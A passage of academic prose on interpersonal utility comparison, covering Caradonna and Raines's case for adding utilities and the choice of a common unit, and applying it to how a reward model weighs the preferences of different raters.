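Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must add up utilities if the planner uses only the comparisons that a common unit supports, otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, and treats everyone alike. This result supports adding utilities but doesn't determine which unit to use. When people rank lotteries by expected utility and their preferences are varied enough, only two basic kinds of transformation, and mixtures of them, can supply a common unit. One kind shifts probability by fixed amounts, as in the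 table, and leads to Harsanyi's weighted sums. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, shifting probability from the worst to the best gives the equal-range rule. The other kind multiplies the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same factor, and leads to a rule that multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome instead of adding them. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing between admissible units requires further economic or moral considerations.

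There may also be no admissible unit. If $x$ and $y$ were the only responses, any change that helped Ana would hurt Ben, so no change could add the same positive amount for both. This theory would then help the developer least in the kind of conflict that a reward model has to settle.

Each of these units therefore requires a judgment about which gains to different people count as equal, whether the developer equates their dollars, minutes, ranges, ratings or JNDs. Defenders of the JND, such as Argenziano and Gilboa, can reply that developers can at least estimate it from choices alone, without prices, clocks or statements about strength of feeling, and without asking raters to imagine lotteries between chatbot answers. This is a practical advantage in counting JNDs, but the claim that Ana's and Ben's JNDs matter equally still comes from a moral axiom.
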